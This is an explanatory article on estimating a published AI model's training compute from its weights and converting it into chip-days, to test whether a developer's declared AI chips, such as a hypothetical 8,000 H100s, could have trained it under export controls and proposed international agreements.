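# Checking a model's estimated training compute against its developer's declared AI chips

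## What is compared: training compute and declared chips

Training compute is the total calculation used to make an AI model. When a developer publishes a model, outsiders can estimate its training compute, then work out how many AI chips the training would have needed and for how long. Comparing this with the chips the developer has declared is one way to look for undisclosed hardware.

In a hypothetical case, Developer A publishes a model, and analysts estimate that training it took 3×10^25 arithmetic operations. Developer A has declared 8,000 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. The check is whether those chips could have trained the model. If they could not, then either Developer A used other chips or one of the numbers is wrong.

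### Operations, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training usually starts from random values. The computers feed in a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Nearly all of the work is additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

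An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of floating-point operations (FLOP) at once. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses that speed as its unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. The paper puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and the power draw of one at 700 watts. On those figures, Developer A's 8,000 chips cost about $250 million and draw 5.6 megawatts, not counting cooling, and purchases on that scale tend to leave traces.

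When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file, count the parameters, see how they are arranged, and work out how many operations the model needs to process each token (a word or a piece of one). The file does not show how much text the developer trained on, so analysts have to take that from the developer's own account or infer it. With a closed model, they would have to guess the size as well. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of about 4×10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Developer A's model took six to eight times as much as these.

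### Why governments count chips

The United States restricts which countries and companies can buy advanced AI chips. In October 2022 it imposed controls on sales to China, partly out of concern that the chips might be used to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). If a company under such controls publishes a model that its licensed chips could not have trained, chips may be getting past the controls.

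Proposals for international limits on training are a further reason. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Developer A's run would be thirty times the limit. The draft would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, and much of the ban's enforcement would depend on this rule. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who wanted to exceed the limit in a reasonable time would need more chips than the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

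Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, argue that chips are better to monitor than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little physical space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which is harder partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

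### The balance

The comparison rests on a balance between what a stock of chips could have delivered and what its owner needed from it:

chips × time × peak speed × utilisation = final training run + everything else the chips did

Peak speed is the FLOP/s in the chip's specification. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the developer turns into useful work, and it is always below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. The final training run is the part of the developer's compute that analysts can estimate from the published model. Everything else includes failed runs, experiments, earlier models, and inference, which means running finished models for users.

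From an assumed training time, chip speed and utilisation, an analyst can calculate the required chip count, which is the number of chips needed to deliver the estimated training compute. The gap is the amount by which this count exceeds the number of declared chips that were available for training. It counts as evidence only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the inputs.

A good deal depends on the time. Shavit rounds an H100 to 10^15 FLOP/s and assumes perfect utilisation. On those terms 8,000 H100s would finish Developer A's run in a little over six weeks, and about 950 would finish it in a year. So the declared stock is not obviously too small. Whether it was big enough turns on how long Developer A had, how far short of perfect its chips ran, and how many of them were busy with something else. (Shavit has a reason for his generous assumption. He wants to know the smallest number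 of chips a cheat could manage with, so that inspectors do not check too few. For what a developer probably used, the assumption is far too kind.)

Inspectors who know what chips a data centre has can use the same comparison to look for a forbidden training run. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for such a run. In Developer A's case, the model is public and the chips are in doubt.

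### Four meanings of "declared"

How much a shortfall proves depends on where the figure of 8,000 came from, because people use "declared" for four different kinds of number.

In the strict sense, a declaration is a report that an agreement requires someone to make. Baker and colleagues use the word for confidential self-reporting by organisations that own or use thousands of high-end AI chips. These organisations would report the clusters they own and what they do with them, and the other parties would check that the reports were accurate and complete. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to report every cluster above the 16-chip line, and the authorities would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip makers and server vendors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more modest start, with a unique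 identifier for each advanced chip and a registry shared among allied states. Under any such scheme, "undeclared" would have a definite meaning and an omission would be a violation.

No such scheme appears to be in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the diplomacy of 2026 has produced much looser commitments. In September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the mechanism for notifying each other of incidents was still not operational by mid-November. The accord in that headline commits ten countries to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later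 that week and agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of these reports mentions a duty on states to declare their chips. That doesn't prove there is none, but a promise by Washington and Beijing to open their chip inventories to each other would have been the headline. Real comparisons therefore have to use one of the other three kinds of number.

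Export licences are the most official of them. Before November 2026, US law required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, then extended the system to rented computing power. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a restricted-country company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*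 (2026), and also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

A licence permits chips to be shipped but doesn't show that they were shipped or installed. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200 and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them, so a count of licensed chips could be well above the number that arrived. It could also be well below the number in use, because licences miss smuggled chips, chips made at home, and chips that buyers acquired before they needed permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching customs data for chip imports far beyond what a country's declared facilities need, but notes that local manufacture and the use of older chips, which a licence count also misses, would defeat the method.

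Export licensing rules include some reporting duties. Recipients in the five newly added countries don't need a licence if they are headquartered in the United States and the shipments are reported. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a monthly report by the recipient, while Morrison Foerster describes a report by the exporter. Either way, the duty falls on companies under American law and covers certain shipments rather than a company's whole stock of chips. Malaysia may introduce a national reporting requirement. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), published by The Vanguard USA, reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA is a small outlet, so this report deserves some caution until the Malaysian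 government publishes a text.

Another source is what a company says about itself in a technical report, an interview or a document for investors. Developer A's figure of 8,000 chips could easily come from such a statement. Nobody has to check these figures, and companies may have reasons to understate or overstate them. A company that holds smuggled chips will leave them out, while a company seeking investors may round up. A developer may also truthfully state how many chips ran the final training of one model. Readers who mistake that number for its whole stock will find a shortfall as soon as they allow for any other work.

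An outside analyst's estimate of a developer's chips differs from the developer's own declaration, though people often list the two together. Analysts build these estimates from sales figures, shipping records, satellite images and power use, and the ranges can be very wide. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the bottom of that range is more than twelve times Developer A's stock. When the chip figure is an estimate, a shortfall shows only that two estimates are inconsistent, and the analyst may have undercounted the chips.

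### Undeclared use and undeclared chips

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements distinguish two ways of hiding a training run. A developer can run a secret job on chips that inspectors know about, or use chips they don't know about.

Shavit describes a "Prover", who wants to show that it is following the rules, and a "Verifier", who wants to be sure of it. In his scheme, each AI chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The Prover would keep a record of every training run to account for those fingerprints, and the Verifier would inspect a random sample of chips and check that their logged fingerprints match the Prover's records. This covers only known chips, so Shavit adds a directory of chip owners to address Provers who buy more without declaring them. He thinks a directory is feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide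 could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the sizes suited to efficient training. Monitors would count chips as they left those factories and use each chip's identifier to trace it to its owner.

Baker and colleagues make the same division in their framework. Inspectors must establish that no large undeclared job ran on declared clusters and, separately, that no large undeclared clusters exist. They need both because a rational cheat will choose whichever route carries the smaller risk of getting caught. The two checks also need different tools, since power meters and devices that intercept the traffic between chips can expose a secret job in a known data centre, but not in one that nobody has found.

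Comparing a model's training compute with its developer's declared chips is a test for undeclared chips. If Developer A secretly trained its model on its 8,000 declared chips, there would be no gap between the two, even if doing so seriously broke the rules. A gap appears only when the training took more compute than the declared chips could have supplied, which means other chips must have been used.

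This holds without ambiguity only when the analyst compares the training run with the entire declared stock. Say Developer A claims that 5,000 of its chips were busy serving customers, and the run turns out to be too large for the remaining 3,000 but not for all 8,000. Either hidden chips or a false claim about the 5,000, which is a case of undeclared use, would explain that. Every deduction for other work that rests on the developer's word creates the same ambiguity.

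The other chips may appear in someone else's inventory. Shavit considers a government that makes several firms contribute to a single training run, and each of those firms might have declared its own chips honestly. Developer A's gap would then disappear once the analyst counted chips across the whole country. Developer A might also have rented chips abroad. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would cover the use of chips as well as their ownership, so they should reveal a large rental that a company's statement of what it owns would miss.

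Shavit's Prover breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply, so a Prover with a secret stock of chips would be foolish to publish a model too large for its declared ones. Today's developers have no agreement on declarations, so a developer that publishes such a model has broken no promise about its chips, although the chips may have reached it in breach of American export law.

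## Estimating training compute from a released model's weights

Analysts usually estimate a language model's final training run by counting its operations:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those a model uses to process a single token. An analyst can count them almost exactly from the published files, so most of the uncertainty in the compute estimate comes from the number of training tokens.

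### Why the factor is six

Each token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass.

In the forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a grid of weights and adds up the products, so every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts this pair as 2 FLOP because chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds. Epoch AI warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some software counts the pair as one operation, so an analyst who mixes the two conventions will be wrong by a factor of two.

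The backward pass calculates how to adjust the weights. It starts from the error in the prediction and goes through the layers in reverse, doing two calculations at each layer. The first gives each weight's contribution to the error. The second gives the contribution of each of the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculations because those inputs were its outputs. (In symbols, if the layer computes y = Wx and g is the error gradient for y, the two calculations are gxᵀ and Wᵀg.) Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

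Updating the weights is a separate step, but developers do it only once per batch of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens for its V4-Pro model, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With batches that large, the update adds almost no compute per token.

The formula is an approximation that overcounts compute for the embedding table, where the model only looks up a row of numbers for each token. For the original 2017 Transformer, the formula gives about 9.5×10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0×10^18. Embeddings made up 62 million of that model's 210 million parameters. They matter much less in large modern models. V4-Pro's embedding table, for example, has only about 2% as many parameters as the model uses per token.

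The formula also undercounts attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the sequence, because that work grows with sequence length. On Epoch AI's formula for ordinary attention, an attention layer as wide as V4-Pro's would take about 30% more compute than its parameter count implies at 4,000 tokens, and more than five times as much at 64,000. V4-Pro compresses its attention to avoid most of this extra compute. For a model that doesn't, an analyst should do the longer count, which needs only the architecture and the sequence lengths used in training.

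### What the published files contain

Anyone who downloads V4-Pro can work out that it has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects six of them for each token. The other experts do no computation for that token in the forward or backward pass. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

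Using total instead of active parameters is the easiest way to get a very wrong estimate of training compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the active parameters give 9.7×10^24 FLOP. The total would give 3.2×10^26, 33 times too high. The mistake is tempting because the total gets the attention. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* called V4-Pro the largest open-weights model based on its 1.6 trillion total parameters.

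The files also show the number format in which the developer stored the weights, which may not be the format it used in training. V4-Pro's experts are stored in FP4, which uses 4 bits per number, but DeepSeek introduced FP4 in post-training, the stage after the main training run on general text. The format doesn't change the operation count, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for it, but it does affect how fast a chip can do the operations.

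Restarts and discarded work leave no record in the released files. DeepSeek reports that V4's training was unstable and that it sometimes rolled the model back to an earlier saved state, discarding work the chips had already done. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. An estimate based on the published model leaves out the compute used for the specialists, experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that the experiments and abandoned runs are a large omission.

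### How many tokens?

Suppose that Developer A's files show 100 billion active parameters and that its report mentions "tens of trillions" of training tokens without giving a figure. Analysts settle on about 50 trillion:

6 × (1×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 3×10^25 FLOP

The estimate is proportional to the token count. It would be 1×10^25 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens and 9×10^25 FLOP for 150 trillion.

A precise token count from the developer would narrow this range, but developers don't always give one. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, report that Alibaba gave a figure of 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models but has published no count for the later Qwen3.8. They also found no total for models from two other Chinese developers. If a published count is the size of the dataset, the analyst has to multiply it by the number of times the developer went through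 the data. The amount of text per token also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 5.9 bytes of Arabic text per token for Qwen3.8 and 2.0 for a smaller model, MiniCPM5-2B, so the same Arabic text makes almost three times as many tokens for the second model. For English web text the difference was under 5%.

The larger problem is that the token count comes from the company under scrutiny. If Developer A had hidden chips, it could report a count consistent with its declared chips, and analysts could not disprove it from the weights.

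If a developer doesn't disclose how many tokens it trained a model on, analysts can estimate the number from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its parameters and training data grow. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated that the efficient balance is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives 2 trillion tokens for Developer A's model, far fewer than developers now use. V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, and V4-Flash, a smaller model with 13 billion active parameters, on about 2,460. Applied to Developer A's model, these ratios give 67 trillion and 246 trillion tokens.

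DeepSeek trained both models on almost the same amount of text, 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported a similar 36 trillion. The token counts of recent runs are therefore probably a better guide than any ratio. They suggest that 50 trillion is a little high for Developer A, though not unreasonable for a newer and larger model. The bottom of the range is about half what DeepSeek and Alibaba reported, and the top is more than four times what they reported.

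Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes fitting a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then using it to find the compute that would explain a new model's scores. This gives an estimate in FLOP without a token count. It assumes that the new model's developer was about as efficient as the others, so Epoch AI tries to compare models with similar algorithms. If Developer A had found a better training method, analysts would overestimate its model's training compute and might wrongly conclude that its declared chips could not account for it.

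### Can analysts read the training length from the weights?

As of November 2026, there appears to be no validated method for estimating training compute from a released model's weights. The closest published work is by Zhang and colleagues, who studied how often certain tokens appeared in the training of four open models. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, and training moves the row away from its starting values. One of the Qwen3.8 models has 243 spare rows that no text can select. Their typical size was 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, so untrained rows are easy to tell from trained ones.

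The researchers then used public text to estimate how common the ordinary tokens were, plotted row size against frequency, and used the curve to estimate the frequency of the tokens they were interested in. For two of the models, the results were within a factor of about four of a separate estimate from the text. For the other two, they were more than 50 times too low, because the rows of very common tokens stop growing and start to shrink.

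Even a perfect version of this method would give only each token's share of the training text, not the total number of tokens. To convert shares into counts, the researchers had to assume a total, and they used Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.

The overall magnitude of the weights isn't much help in estimating training compute. Weights tend to grow early in training, but developers usually apply weight decay, which shrinks them slightly at every update, and the two effects eventually balance. In the training run documented in *OPEN-1B* (2026), some attention weights stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. *Diffract* (2026) reports that the magnitude of the weights peaked at about 100 billion tokens and then declined. Developer A's 50 trillion tokens would be hundreds of times more than either figure.

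The weights of larger models may take longer to settle. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracked the Pythia family of open models. In the smallest model, one group of weights had fallen 46% from its peak by the end of training, while the same group was still growing in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But how quickly weights settle also depends on training settings that a developer can keep private.

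Other researchers have used a model's weights to learn about its fine-tuning data instead of its training compute. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in small models' fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) finds public text that can stand in for a model's fine-tuning data, though the developer may have used different text.

### When the count misleads

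The formula assumes that the developer trained the published model from scratch in one run, which is often not the case. The Decoder reports that between V3 and V4, DeepSeek released V3.1, V3.2, R1 and R1-0528, all on V3's 685-billion-parameter design. A shared design doesn't show whether the developer started again or continued from existing weights. An analyst who assumed a fresh start each time could count five full training runs for the V3 family when there may have been only one.

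Analysts can test whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether two sets of weights came from independent training runs. The test simulates many alternative copies of each model's weights to judge whether the similarity between the real pair could be chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a fingerprint based on a model's tokens, and its similarity scores followed the known relationships in a pool of 32 models. Neither method is reliable against a developer who wants to hide where its model came from. For example, reordering a model's internal units after fine-tuning can break the assumptions of the simpler independence test.

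Whether to count the earlier training depends on the question. Epoch AI includes a pretrained base model's compute in a model's total and records fine-tuning separately. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) on the EU's AI Act also count the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses. This makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how capable a model might be, but it is wrong for counting chips. If Developer A had built on another company's open weights, that company's chips would have done the earlier training, and the formula would suggest a gap that didn't exist. If it had built on its own earlier model, its chips would have done all the training, but over a longer period.

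Synthetic data and reinforcement learning have the opposite effect, because they use compute that the formula leaves out. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and training rewards the good ones. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about a third of the compute needed to train on one, but a developer may generate far more text than it keeps. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and its guidelines count the compute for all 100. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and the samples are equally long, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

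How much this adds for a typical model is unclear. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. Adding 14% to Developer A's estimate would give 3.4×10^25 FLOP, well inside the range that the token count already allows. But their figures predate most of today's reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that synthetic data and self-play make it harder to separate the stages of training, and that few developers disclose how they divide their compute among them. An analyst who counts only the main run may therefore miss a real gap between the compute used and the chips declared.

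These choices can also determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's 9.7×10^24 FLOP is just below that, and counting another 4% would put it above.

### How Epoch AI ranks and grades its estimates

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers counting training operations to multiplying the number of chips by training time, peak speed and utilisation, because utilisation is usually a guess. It estimates compute from benchmark scores when details of the model and its training are scarce.

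A better reason to avoid hardware estimates when checking declared chips is that an estimate based on those chips will always fit them, so the check would be circular. Benchmark estimates can have the same problem, since Epoch AI may combine them with what it knows about a developer's computing resources. Its database records which method it used for each model, which is worth checking before using a figure for this purpose.

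Epoch AI also grades its confidence in each entry, and each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The last column applies these intervals to Developer A's central estimate.

| Grade | Margin either way | Typical basis | Range around 3×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reports the details, or the assumptions leave little room for error | 1×10^25 to 9×10^25 |
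| Likely | 10 times | An unclear detail could change the result several-fold | 3×10^24 to 3×10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | Plausible ranges stand in for key facts, as with GPT-4 | 1×10^24 to 9×10^26 |

Developer A's range is as wide as the Confident grade, which is generous for a token count based on the phrase "tens of trillions". If its report had said nothing about the data, Likely would be the safer grade. At the low end of that wider range, 8,000 H100s could finish the run in under a week, on Shavit's assumption of perfect utilisation. At the high end, they would need more than a year.

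## Converting training compute into chip-hours

If utilisation were perfect, as Shavit assumes, Developer A's 8,000 H100s would finish a run of 3×10^25 FLOP in a little over six weeks. Published figures for large training runs mostly fall between 18% and 60% of peak speed, and at those rates the same chips would need between ten weeks and eight months. This range is narrower than the ninefold uncertainty in the token count, but it can still change whether the compute estimate appears to match the declared chips.

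### From FLOP to chip-days

If the final training run is the only job the chips have to do, an analyst can rearrange the balance between chips and work to find the required chip count:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Peak speed is in FLOP per second, so the time has to be in seconds too. An H100's peak speed is 989×10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and would be different in another format. Suppose that Developer A achieved 35% of it:

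989×10^12 × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.0×10^19 FLOP per chip per day

3×10^25 ÷ 3.0×10^19 ≈ 1.0 million chip-days

The estimated training compute converts to about 24 million chip-hours. Developer A would have needed 11,100 chips to finish in 90 days, 8,000 to finish in 125 days, or about 2,750 to finish in a year. Erben and colleagues put the training time of recent large models at two to four months. Developer A's declared stock of 8,000 chips would be 3,100 short for a 90-day run but enough for a run of 125 days, or just over four months.

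It is better to calculate chip-days before choosing a training time, because chip-days depend only on the training compute and the throughput each chip achieved, and they still make sense if the cluster grew during the run. Developer A could have used 4,000 chips for 30 days and then 8,000 for another 110, which also comes to 1.0 million chip-days.

### Why chips run below their peak speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic circuits are busy, and they can work only on data that has arrived from memory. According to Epoch AI, memory has not sped up as much as processing, so a chip that handles a lot of data spends part of its time waiting. Some calculations also have to wait for the results of others. Even without delays from communication between chips, image-processing neural networks reached only 30% to 75% of peak speed in Epoch AI's single-chip tests.

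Chips in large training runs lose time waiting for data from other chips. Developer A's 100 billion active parameters would take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore spread a model over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. They often arrange the chips in a pipeline, where each group handles a block of layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group is idle at the start of each round, and the first is idle at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates this idle time at about 15–25% for a pipeline of four groups, and the time that 64 chips lose to exchanging data at about 10–15%. If the two losses are independent, together they take up about 24–36% of the chips' time.

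According to the same guide, network congestion can also make a job run two to three times slower if it is placed on randomly chosen machines in a 512-chip cluster.

Export controls can lower utilisation without changing a chip's peak speed in 16-bit formats. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with US rules. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reports that the link between H800s in the same server carries 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. To compensate, DeepSeek fitted each server with eight fast network cards and avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the multiplications of a single layer across several chips and depends heavily on that link. A developer with the same chips and less skilled engineers would probably achieve lower utilisation and need more chips than the peak speed suggests.

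Failures waste time because one broken chip can stop a whole run. The developer then has to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved. The time lost seems to vary a lot. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's chips reached 21% of peak speed when pretraining was running steadily, but averaged 18% because they were slow to warm up after restarts. Restarts therefore reduced their output by about a seventh.

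*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models, accounts for such losses separately with goodput, the share of the chips' work that advances the training. It divides the training compute by utilisation and then by goodput. If Developer A's 35% utilisation is for steady running and the developer lost a tenth of its work to failures, the run would need 1.1 million chip-days, or 139 days on 8,000 chips. Rolling a model back to an earlier state, as DeepSeek did with V4, lowers goodput further.

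Developers also make their chips repeat work on purpose. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so a developer can discard some and have the chips recalculate them when they are needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that claims a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10^25. That 50% increase would be large, since repeating the entire forward pass once would add only a third (2 FLOP to the usual 6 per parameter per token).

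Whether an analyst needs to correct for this depends on which utilisation rate they use. Developers usually publish model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that training the model requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. If Developer A's chips repeated as much work as in Scher and Thiergart's example, a model utilisation of 35% would correspond to a hardware utilisation of 52.5%.

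Mixing the two measures gives wrong answers. An analyst who combined the 52.5% with the original 3×10^25 FLOP would calculate that a 90-day run needs 7,400 chips, and would wrongly conclude that Developer A's 8,000 were enough. Another who multiplied the FLOP by 1.5 but kept the 35% would get 16,700 chips, and a shortfall almost three times the correct size. The 6 × active parameters × tokens formula leaves out repeated work, so it belongs with model utilisation.

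### A check against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to test the 35%. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, and the full training took about 2.79 million chip-hours. The model activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) also notes. The training compute was therefore:

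6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. At 35% utilisation, the formula predicts:

3.3×10^24 ÷ (989×10^12 × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2.64 million chip-hours

This estimate is about 5% below DeepSeek's figure of 2.79 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. An analyst who knew the length of the run but not the number of chips would have estimated about 1,940 chips, about 110 too few.

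The calculation can also be reversed to estimate utilisation from chip-hours. H800s running at peak speed for 2.79 million chip-hours could have performed 9.9×10^24 FLOP. Training V3 took 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is about 33%. The true rate for the main run was probably slightly higher, because the chip-hours include later stages of training and the 14.8 trillion tokens do not.

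The 33% utilisation is relative to the chip's 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high, so utilisation relative to that peak would be about 17%. Either figure gives the right number of chips if the analyst pairs it with the matching peak speed. Combining the 33% with the FP8 speed would give half the correct number.

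V3's chip-hours can also be scaled up to estimate Developer A's without choosing a utilisation rate. Developer A's run took about nine times as much compute as V3's, so at the same compute per chip-hour it would have needed about 25.5 million H800-hours, or 133 days on 8,000 chips. This assumes only that Developer A used a similar type of chip about as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

The two sides of the V3 calculation match, which suggests the formula is sound. The match can't confirm DeepSeek's chip count, though, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours.

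### Other published rates

Epoch AI's 2022 advice is to assume 30% utilisation for large language models. The figures it had collected by then varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached about 25% and Google's GShard 39%, while a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximise utilisation reached 43–52%. Google reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model.

Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%, but they take it from the same Epoch AI article, so it is not independent evidence. It also provides little information about how the newest chips and models perform.

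Beam's 18% is lower than any of those older measurements, even though better software should have raised utilisation since then. The chip may be part of the reason. Beam's developers used Nvidia's B300, which has a 16-bit peak speed of 2,250×10^12 FLOP/s, more than twice that of an H100. If memory and networks have not sped up as much, a faster chip will spend more of its time waiting for data. Even so, a B300 running at 21% does about a third more useful work per second than an H100 at 35%. A utilisation rate measured on one type of chip is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

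Mixture-of-experts models may also be harder to run efficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* compared several such models on 64 chips. Over much of the training, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters needed fewer FLOP to reach a given error rate than one with 7 to 8.5 billion. Dividing each run's FLOP by its measured utilisation, which gives a figure proportional to chip-hours, changed the comparison. A design that saves FLOP may therefore save a smaller share of chip-hours, or none.

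This is a problem for anyone who estimates chips from active parameters. A sparse model has a low FLOP count, and an analyst who also applies a utilisation rate from an older model that uses all its parameters for every token may underestimate the chips twice over. However, the experiment was small. Its largest runs used about 10^22 FLOP, 3,000 times less than Developer A's, and DeepSeek's 33% utilisation shows that a large mixture-of-experts run can use its chips reasonably well.

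Some of the higher published rates are targets or assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%. The European Commission assumes 50% in examples that show developers how to estimate their compute. The table applies the various rates to Developer A's run, using the H100's 16-bit peak speed throughout.

| Utilisation | Source of the rate | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Days needed on 8,000 H100s |
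|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, average including restarts | 21,700 | 244 |
| 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady running | 18,600 | 209 |
| 30% | Epoch AI, advice from 2022 | 13,000 | 146 |
| 33% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, implied by its figures | 11,800 | 133 |
| 35% | Assumption for Developer A | 11,100 | 125 |
| 40% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, minimum target | 9,800 | 110 |
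| 50% | European Commission, worked examples | 7,800 | 88 |
| 60% | Erben and colleagues, top of their range | 6,500 | 73 |

An analyst can avoid picking a row by calculating the utilisation Developer A would have needed, which is about 49% to finish in 90 days on 8,000 H100s. Some teams have reached that, so a 90-day run on the declared chips can't be ruled out. But 49% is well above what DeepSeek achieved with V3, so if Developer A reported a 90-day run on those chips, it would be fair to ask how it reached that utilisation.

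### The EU's rules for estimating compute

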